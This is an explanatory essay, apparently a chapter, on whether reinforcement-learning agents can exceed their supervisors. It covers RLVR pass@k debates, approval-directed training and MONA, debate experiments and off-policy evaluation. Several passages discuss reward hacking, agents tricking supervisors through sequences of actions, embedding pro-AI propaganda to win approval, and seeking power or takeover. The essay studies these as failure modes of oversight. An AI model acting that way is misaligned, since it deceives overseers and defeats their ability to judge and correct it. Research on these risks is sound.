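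Language models imitate human writing during pre-training. Many developers then train them further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer but nobody grades the individual steps that led to it. The model receives a reward if its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or if its code for a programming problem passes a set of tests.

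This training clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached the question by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

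chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models beat their base models (the same models before this training) when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

| | Base model | After training |
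|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved in one attempt | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average share solved in 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several families of models. The base models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could, and they assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that training with reward makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions gave it new methods and extended the range of problems it could solve.

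A model with 256 attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since wrong code hardly ever passes every test. The researchers leave open whether much longer training would change the results, and suggest that better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment might.

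Replying in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept most of the measurements but dispute the conclusion. They point out that pass@256 has almost no room to rise on most training problems. Developers typically sample about eight attempts per problem at each update. If one of the eight is correct, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is then about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on fewer solutions and can push out rare solutions to other problems.

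In Chen and colleagues' own training run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the share of problems in two test sets that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the share of difficult test problems it solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's.

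This shows that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the gains are new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been very hard. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 would also raise pass@256 a great deal without a new kind of solution. Yue and colleagues concede a matching weakness in their own measure, since even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Part of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about how rare a solution has to be before it counts as absent.

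Other studies of the models' internals have produced mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a significant one by the end. The paper presents this as direct evidence that training builds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concluded that training changes the probabilities of the final outputs but not those internal representations. The two findings are compatible, because a model could acquire some new features and keep its old representation of arithmetic errors. Neither establishes whether training lets a model solve problems it previously could not.

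Some of the more practical research tries to preserve abilities that training tends to destroy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method for retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model gets right only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's advantage to this retention. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. Many algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so they learn nothing when every attempt fails. Easier versions of the problem can give the model its first successes.

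On either view, the trained policy has a higher expected return than the imitator's. If a clone jumps on 2 per cent of its visits to state 2, for example, sampling at a low temperature would eliminate the jumps, but rewarding the clone for the coins can make it jump every time. The dispute matters for how far such training can go. If training only picks out solutions that the base model already produces occasionally, it can't do better than the best of those solutions. That limit could still be well above what any one person can do, because the base model learned from the writing of many people.

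### Anthropic's training-code task

The experiments on checked answers compare a model only with its own earlier version, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, includes a comparison with humans. With each new release of Claude, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

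Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. By that estimate, the models passed the human level between the two releases.

These figures are Anthropic's own, for its own product. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that it does not represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person doing the same task, is more informative. But the human figure covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show the most people could achieve in a week.

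The result also doesn't show which part of Claude's training produced the gain. Claude can time every version of the code during the test, so it doesn't have to know in advance which change will help. It combines a trained policy with this trial and error, much as AlphaGo combines its policy with search during a game.

### What the agents needed from their supervisors

The cases differ in what the agent passed and in where human judgement entered the score.

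| Agent | What it passed | Source of the score | Human part in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | A clone of human players | Wins and losses | The rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | A network trained on human games | Wins and losses | The rules of Go |
| Backflipping robot | People's ability to demonstrate a flip | A reward learned from pairs of clips | Choosing the better clip |
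| TGRL agents | Supervising programs with 40% or 80% success | The task's reward | Defining success |
| Language models with checked answers | Their own base models, at the first attempt | Answer keys and code tests | Writing the keys and tests |
| Claude on training code | A researcher with four to eight hours | Running time and correctness checks | Choosing the goal and the checks |

In all six cases, the agent could earn credit for an action that its supervisor would have advised against. A Go teacher may dislike a move, but the agent still gets credit for it if it helps to win. The backflip case depends most on human judgement, because the score comes only from a person's preferences. That agent became better at the task than its supervisors, but it couldn't learn to tell two flips apart if they saw no difference between them.

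An independent score was not always enough. In Lava Crossing, the reward was so hard to reach that an agent without a supervisor learned nothing. Similarly, a language model that never solves a problem gets no reward from it. Human examples help by making the first successes likely enough to learn from. AlphaGo Zero didn't need them because every game of Go has a winner, so even two players making random moves produce a useful signal.

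### Where no independent score exists

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. A letter, for example, may meet some of the requirements in a request and miss others. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn each request into a checklist, have a language model check every item, and train on the resulting score. This raised results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. They chose a setting where fixed rules could verify the improvement afterwards, so the result shows that a model's judgement can replace a true check when one exists, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that have none. The researchers also warn that partial credit can reward incomplete answers.

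Research is a harder case. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

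Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, a task that has no such rubric. Its closest measurement is of how well models choose the next step in an investigation. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken an unhelpful turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the tested model's idea was better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

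The selection favours the models, since the person could have done better at every moment chosen. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If this rate and the rate for the selected moments both hold for Mythos Preview, people would have to take an unhelpful turn at more than about two-thirds of all moments of both kinds for it to beat them more than half the time.

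## Whether a supervisor's approval limits the agent

When a task has no answer key, a person's judgement has to serve as the score. In Christiano's approval-directed design, the agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to his supervisor, Hugh. Christiano therefore concluded that the lesser of their two abilities limits Arthur's decisions.

Hugh might still want such an agent, because Arthur is fast and cheap to run. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so he might decide in a second what Hugh would need an hour to assess. Arthur can then beat the policy Hugh follows when busy, even if he never beats Hugh's considered judgement.

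### The argument in premises

It is tempting to go further and conclude that an agent trained on approval can never act better than its supervisor acts. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The agent takes the action it expects the supervisor to rate highest.
2. The supervisor rates the best action highest only if they can tell that it is the best.
3. Anyone who can tell that an action is the best could have chosen it without help.

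Christiano's claim about the lesser ability needs only the first two.

The first premise describes the design, but the results depend on how the supervisor uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1,000, the expected rating for crossing is about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

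The second premise is too strong, because a supervisor can rank the best action highest for partly wrong reasons. Suppose a supervisor in the running example plans the whole route correctly but has to guess the reward for the jump.

| Guess for the jump | Highest-rated actions (states 0, 1, 2) | Agent's return from state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | left, down, stop | 4 |
| 1 to 2.2 | left, down, jump | 4 |
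| 2.2 to 4.9 | left, on, jump | 4 |
| Above 4.9 | right, on, jump | 8.1 |

Suppose a supervisor guesses that the reward is 5 when it is actually 10, and so expects the long route to return 4.05. An agent that follows the supervisor's ratings takes that route and earns 8.1, twice what the supervisor expected.

Errors in a supervisor's ratings can also make a more capable agent do worse. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest rating. One action is worth 4, every alternative is worth nothing, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. With one alternative, the agent chooses a worthless action about 8 per cent of the time. With 100 alternatives, it does so about two-thirds of the time. An agent that considers more actions is more likely to choose one the supervisor has overrated, so its decisions can be worse than either party's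 ability would suggest.

Christiano hoped to keep Arthur from searching for actions that Hugh misjudges by making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of such a search, so Arthur would not carry it out. But Hugh would then have to rate steps of reasoning correctly, and he may be no better at that than at rating actions.

### What the supervisor assumes will happen next

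A rating also depends on who the supervisor imagines taking the later actions. Three supervisors in the running example would all play "left, down, stop" themselves. The first recognises that jumping is worth 10 once the agent suggests it, but rates every action as if the supervisor would then take over and play as usual. The second also recognises the jump's value, but rates each action assuming the agent will continue with its current policy. The third believes that jumping earns nothing. Each supervisor rates all the actions, the agent adopts the highest-rated ones, and the supervisor rates them again.

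| Round | Assumes their own later actions | Assumes the agent's later actions | Thinks the jump worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, down, jump | left, down, jump | left, down, stop |
| 2 | left, down, jump | left, on, jump | left, down, stop |
| 3 | left, down, jump | right, on, jump | left, down, stop |
| Return from state 0 | 4 | 8.1 | 4 |

A supervisor who assumes that they will choose the later actions themselves keeps rating "on" at 0.9 against 2 for "down", and "right" at 1.8 against 4 for "left", so further rounds change nothing. A supervisor who assumes that the agent will choose them sees after the first round that it now jumps, and raises "on" to 9. After the second round, they raise "right" to 8.1. This supervisor never has to plan a three-step route, because they only need to know what the agent does in the next state and how much that is worth.

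Keeping up with the agent doesn't help a supervisor who wrongly thinks the jump is worthless, because the agent never jumps and the supervisor never sees what a jump does. A single accidental jump would correct the belief, but only if the supervisor saw it and changed the rating based on the result.

### Whether a good judge could have acted as well

The most disputed premise is that judging well requires being able to act well. It is false for some tasks. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but most people can check 83 and 97 with a pencil. Farquhar and colleagues hold that evaluating plans is generally easier than generating and carrying them out.

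David Lindner, who co-wrote MONA, said in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that he finds research proposals far easier to judge than to produce. He often recognises a student's idea as excellent even though he would not have thought of it. He therefore expects that an agent trained on his feedback could become a much better researcher than he is. This is one researcher's impression, and he did not say how often the proposals he liked had succeeded.

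The advantage of judging over acting depends on the number of options. An empty Go board has 361 possible moves. With enough time, a player who could rate every move correctly could play perfectly by choosing the top-rated one. Nobody can list every possible research proposal, so a researcher may judge well any proposal they see and still never think of the best one.

Whether a supervisor's approval limits the agent also depends on whether the supervisor can check the proposal quickly. If the agent proposes 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, the supervisor can check by multiplying them. The claim that a move wins a game is harder to check, because it covers every reply the opponent could make and the rest of the game after each reply. A supervisor who can't play at the agent's level has little chance of verifying it by thought alone.

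An expert's explanation may make a judge less accurate. Researchers study this through consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. Usually the researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested consultancy on claims about COVID-19, and the accuracy of judges who held mainstream views fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after they heard the adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so the judges' accuracy fell as the advisers improved. An agent trained on approval isn't told to defend wrong answers, but training will reward it for arguing persuasively for a bad action if doing so raises its rating.

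### Rating actions or waiting for results

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval gives up a great deal of performance for little gain in safety. Farquhar and colleagues cite his criticism in the MONA paper. Ngo called training "myopic" when the agent maximises only the score for its next action, which means a discount factor of 0.

Ngo's objection about performance concerns how much the supervisor must foresee. If the agent sends an email, a supervisor who rates actions has to decide immediately whether the email was good. A supervisor who rewards outcomes can give it 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then if the email worked. The learning algorithm credits the email for that later reward, so the supervisor doesn't need to know in advance what makes an email effective. Ngo thought that having to understand the merits of AlphaGo's moves before training it to make them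 would have delayed the program by years or decades.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to forecast long-term effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to grade one action. He preferred to leave the forecast to a human, perhaps with the agent's help, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent selects actions by what people consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need forecasts under either method, but he expected most consequences to appear much sooner, often within minutes.

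Shah also suggested that the supervisor could watch a whole episode before rating each action in it, which would solve the problem with the email. Ngo agreed that this would make the ratings more accurate, but pointed out that it would bring back the danger that approval was supposed to remove. If a series of actions tricks the supervisor into admiring the final result, the supervisor will rate all of those actions highly.

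Ngo's argument about safety rests on an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Then there is an ordinary reward under which the optimal action values are exactly M:

R = M(s, a) − γ max over b of M(s′, b)

The last term is zero if the episode ends. For the supervisor who assumes their own later actions, the formula gives back the original reward for five of the six actions in the running example. For "right", it gives 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The exception is "on", for which it gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.1. An agent that optimises this changed reward over the full horizon would learn "left, down, jump", just like the agent trained on approval. Ngo concluded that training on approval does not by itself prevent an agent from making long-term plans, since planning ahead can help it work out which actions will earn approval.

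The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show which signal a person is likely to get wrong. Nobody rewarding outcomes would think to deduct 8.1 points when the agent enters the third room. Shah mainly argued that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, whereas small errors in approval probably can't. His example was a racing boat that learned to drive in circles because circling scored points. A person rating its actions would not have approved. He also saw no reason to convert approval into a reward, because the ratings already indicate which actions deserve credit, and the agent would have to work that out again from a reward.

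Ngo replied that a person who was watching could just as well give the circling boat a low reward. He added that approval is safe in this way only if the supervisor isn't trying to get much done, because a supervisor who approves of whatever will lead to the most berries will also approve of acquiring the power to collect more. Shah answered that the supervisor would object on seeing the agent try to take over the world for berries.

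Ngo thought that a supervisor of a highly capable agent could only rate an action by predicting its consequences and judging those, so it would be better to judge the actual consequences. Shah thought people often judge by habits and rules of thumb, and can recognise a bad action without predicting its consequences. He conceded that this would probably not be enough for a supervisor less intelligent than the agent. He hoped to keep the supervisor more capable than the agent while letting both surpass an unaided human.

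Ngo also argued that a supervisor's forecasts could mislead them. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the plan for the whole book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them, and they will approve of the paragraph that leads to it.

When Filan put this case to Lindner, Lindner accepted that such a strategy could earn the highest approval. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a trick usually look odd and get lower ratings than ordinary work. Filan suggested that the method fails when a supervisor foresees the impressive result but not how the agent achieves it. A supervisor who can't foresee the result has no reason to approve of the steps towards it, and one who sees how the agent achieves it will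 object. Lindner agreed, but considered the failing case less likely than the other two. Neither had measurements of how common it is.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval signal, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the running example at the point where the agent plays "left, on, jump" and the supervisor must rate "right" against 4 for "left".

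| Basis for the approval | Rating of "right" |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves | 1.8 |
| The supervisor predicts the action's value if the agent continues | 8.1 if they expect "on" and "jump" and know what the jump earns |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | 8.1 if the predictor knows about the coins |
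| The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment | 1.8 |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | 8.1 if the simulator includes the coins |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | 8.1 |

If the supervisor finishes the task, the rating is based on an observed result instead of a forecast, but "right" is still rated 1.8 because the supervisor still goes down. Whether an approval signal uses real results is therefore a separate question from whose later actions produce those results.

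Farquhar and colleagues expect that the supervisor should often predict an action's value by assuming that the agent will continue the task. Requiring supervisors to see how they would complete the plan themselves is safer but probably too restrictive. If approval comes from a prediction market, traders may correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the agent will get it by a trick. If the supervisor finishes the task, the agent may learn to nudge the supervisor into unknowingly completing the trick. Testing actions in a simulator at least protects against tricks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. If approval is based only on the final result in the real environment, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and offers no extra safety.

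### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of relying on a supervisor's approval with a move AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game people understood that it had been brilliant. The researchers think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with their method, because a human supervisor could not have predicted how much it would help.

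A supervisor would probably have rated AlphaGo's move too low, whether they imagined finishing the game themselves or tried to forecast how AlphaGo would continue. Actually finishing the game would not have helped much, since a person might not know how to exploit the position. A panel of experts with time to analyse it might have done better. If AlphaGo finished many simulated games from the position, the results would show the move's value. But because the rules of Go make a perfect simulator, training on those results would give AlphaGo much the same incentives as the outcome rewards it learned from.

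Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the board and thinks hard instead of treating the move as a mistake, and the commentators find it unusual but seem to begin to understand it. Filan suspects that a top professional of the time might have rated it well. He considers some of the computers' opening moves better examples, because these look wrong to people who have not looked about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200 moves.

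His account weakens the claim that people could not have appreciated the move, but an agent trained on approval plays the move only if the supervisor rates it above every alternative. Filan says the onlookers did not see why it was the best move. Lindner accepted that approval would miss some exceptional moves, but thought an agent could still become significantly superhuman without them.

To measure the difference, Filan proposed taking a program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but far below professional level, and using its value estimates as the approval signal for a new agent. Researchers could then see how far the new agent surpassed the original program. Even with exact estimates, the policy improvement theorem would guarantee only that the agent was no worse than that program.

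### Giving the supervisor help

To raise this limit, Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* proposes that the supervisor consult another approval-directed agent as an assistant before rating an action. The agent's decisions are then limited by what the human and the assistant can judge together. Once training produces a better agent, that agent can become the next assistant. The aim is for the team to remain more capable than the agent it rates at every stage.

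This repeated strengthening is called iterated amplification. The team usually breaks a hard question into easier ones. Suppose the supervisor in the running example can only look one step ahead. An assistant that has learned about state 2 tells them it is worth 10, so they rate "on" at 9. An assistant trained on that rating can tell them that state 1 is worth 9, so they rate "right" at 8.1 without anyone having to evaluate the whole route at once.

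Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the original supervisor wrongly insists that jumping earns nothing, the assistants learn this too, and every later rating includes the error. Random mistakes also accumulate when an answer depends on the answers to many sub-questions. If each of 100 sub-questions is answered correctly 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all the answers are right is about 37 per cent.

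Debate is another way to help the judge. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In the example, one debater might defend "right" by claiming that ten coins lie beyond the jump. If the other denies it, the judge doesn't have to evaluate the route, only whether the coins are there, which it may be able to check.

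### Experiments with debate

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in this setting, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from helping the judge assess something beyond their ability.

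In the COVID-19 experiment, no text was hidden from the judges. Debate raised their overall accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Judges who began with sceptical views improved by 7 points, about as much as those with mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change.

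These figures support debate less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and the debate group started well below that. After hearing the arguments, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the group with one adviser. With roughly 100 people in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

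Grouping the judges and weighting their votes by confidence helped more, raising the groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again added nothing.

Language models were less reliable judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though not by a statistically significant amount. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven models discuss what they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The truth therefore had no automatic advantage in these discussions, although the case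 for debate assumes that it does.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer to the judge without a critic. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

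| Task | Debating model | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

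With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. The small changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant.

The logic results are evidence against the premise that a judge must be able to do the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one problem in eight, yet a critic made it considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But being much weaker than the debater was not enough for a judge to benefit, since Qwen3-4B, the code judge furthest behind its debater, gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs of models.

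When debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right answers would, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the agent to repeat it. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Rebuttals seem to matter more when the judge's verdicts serve as the training reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of a deliberately weakened AI judge. The judge was most reliable when given an answer, a criticism and a rebuttal, and least reliable when given only the answer. Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without a rebuttal. The critic could still easily sway the weakened judge.

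These methods all require someone in the discussion to know the relevant fact or be able to work it out. If nobody has ever visited the room with the ten coins, the supervisor, the assistants and the debaters can all reason carefully and still reject the jump. Ngo therefore expected that debates about which action to take would work much better if the judge could also see what happened afterwards.

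## Verifying an improvement without understanding the policy

People who can see the results of an action may not need to follow an argument for it. A spectator who knew only the rules of Go, and could not explain a single move, could have watched AlphaGo beat Fan Hui by five games to none and concluded that AlphaGo was probably the stronger player. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of winning all five games.

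Understanding a policy can mean at least three things: being able to predict what it will do in each state, seeing why an action works, or knowing all the consequences of the action, including those nobody measured. In the running example, a supervisor might know that the agent always jumps in state 2 without knowing why. Learning about the ten coins would explain the jump, but the supervisor still might not know that every jump cracks the floor. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they kept discovering other effects afterward.

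### Comparing results

An outcome test runs two policies and compares their average returns. Luck makes the averages differ a little even when the policies are equally good, so the tester needs enough episodes to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of σ under both policies, and the tester wants to detect a difference of Δ. The usual approximation for the number of episodes per policy is

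n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test will find a difference between two equally good policies one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test will detect a true difference of Δ four times in five. With a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of 0.5, n is about 251. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many episodes, or about 1,000.

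A simulator can reduce the number of episodes needed by giving both policies the same starting state and the same random events. If their returns then have a correlation of 0.75, 63 pairs of episodes are enough.

Large improvements take much less testing to verify. In the variant where a jump gives 12.5 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise, the best policy averages 8.1 from state 0 with a standard deviation of about 4, while the supervisor always gets 4. By the same kind of calculation, about eight episodes of the new policy would usually be enough to detect the gain.

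The tester doesn't have to predict the policy's actions or know why they work. But the result covers only the average measured return, under the conditions of the test. If nobody counts the cracks in the floor, 251 episodes won't reveal them, and running more won't help.

### Testing a policy on old records

Sometimes nobody wants to run the new policy until they know it is better. A hospital, for example, can't try an unproven treatment policy on 251 patients just to see how it compares, but it may have records of what its doctors did and how their patients fared.

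Importance sampling uses such records by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have produced more often. Write π for the supervisor's policy and π′ for the new one. The weight of a recorded episode is

w = π′(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀) × π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁) × …

Each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded action in that state. Averaging w times the return over the recorded episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, provided the supervisor has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

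Suppose the supervisor in the running example departs from their usual action 10 per cent of the time in each state. Starting from state 0, they therefore play "right, on, jump" in one episode out of 1,000. For the best policy, that episode has a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and every other episode has a weight of zero. The estimate averages 8.1 over many episodes, which is the correct value. But with 100 recorded episodes, there is a 90 per cent chance that none follows the long route, and the estimate is then 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is 81.

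The problem gets worse as episodes get longer, because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new one picks one of them 60 per cent of the time. This small change multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04 at each step, so it reaches about 50 after 100 steps and about 2,500 after 200. The tester needs roughly that many times as much data as they would if they could run the new policy directly. If the new policy always picks the same action, the average squared weight doubles at each step and passes 1,000 after ten steps.

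Statisticians can reduce this variance in several ways. They can divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which introduces some bias but would turn the absurd estimate of 81 into 8.1. Doubly robust estimators start from a prediction of the return and use the weights only to correct its errors. Some newer estimators weight each recorded step by how often the new policy would visit that state relative to the old one, instead of multiplying weights along the episode. This helps most in long tasks that keep returning to the same states, but the ratios have to be estimated, and no method can recover the result of an action that nobody tried.

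Importance sampling requires the probability that the new policy would take each recorded action, which a computer can calculate. The supervisor's probabilities are harder to get. A doctor who would choose a treatment 70 per cent of the time doesn't know that figure, so the tester has to estimate it from the records. If the doctor also reacted to something the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looked, the weights will be wrong.

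### Guarantees from limited data

A new policy's estimated value may exceed the supervisor's average only by luck. To address this, Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Their algorithm uses part of the records to search for a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's value. The bound is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If it is below the value of the supervisor's policy, the algorithm returns no new policy.

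The split matters because searching through many policies tends to pick ones that were lucky in the records. If 20 policies are exactly as good as the supervisor's, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

A simple lower bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much data this can take. If no weighted return can be negative or exceed b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true value is no lower than

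average − b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the supervisor in the running example departs from their habits 10 per cent of the time, the largest weighted return is 1,000 × 8.1 = 8,100. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the best policy is worth more than 4 from state 0 would then take about 5.8 million recorded episodes. Running that policy once would show whether it is, because nothing in the basic example depends on chance. Thomas and colleagues used bounds that work better with rare, very large weights. They also tried approximate methods that need less data but do not strictly guarantee the error rate.

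SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) limits where the new policy may differ from the supervisor's. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If an action appears fewer times than a chosen threshold, the new policy must take it exactly as often as the supervisor did in that state. Everywhere else, the algorithm chooses the policy that does best in a model estimated from the records.

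For example, suppose the records contain 50 jumps but only five attempts each at "right" and "on", and the threshold is 20. The new policy will always jump in state 2 but match the supervisor's policy in states 0 and 1. Starting from state 0, it will therefore do only slightly better than the supervisor, although the best policy earns about twice as much.

With high probability, a policy from SPIBB is worse than the supervisor's by no more than a certain margin, and a higher threshold makes that margin smaller. Researchers have since replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one, which lets the policy depart slightly from the supervisor's where there is a moderate amount of data. They have also proved similar guarantees that need fewer records. These guarantees suit a supervisor who mainly worries about ending up worse off, but they favour small departures from familiar behaviour, and an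 agent far better than its supervisor may behave very differently.

### Checking one action at a time

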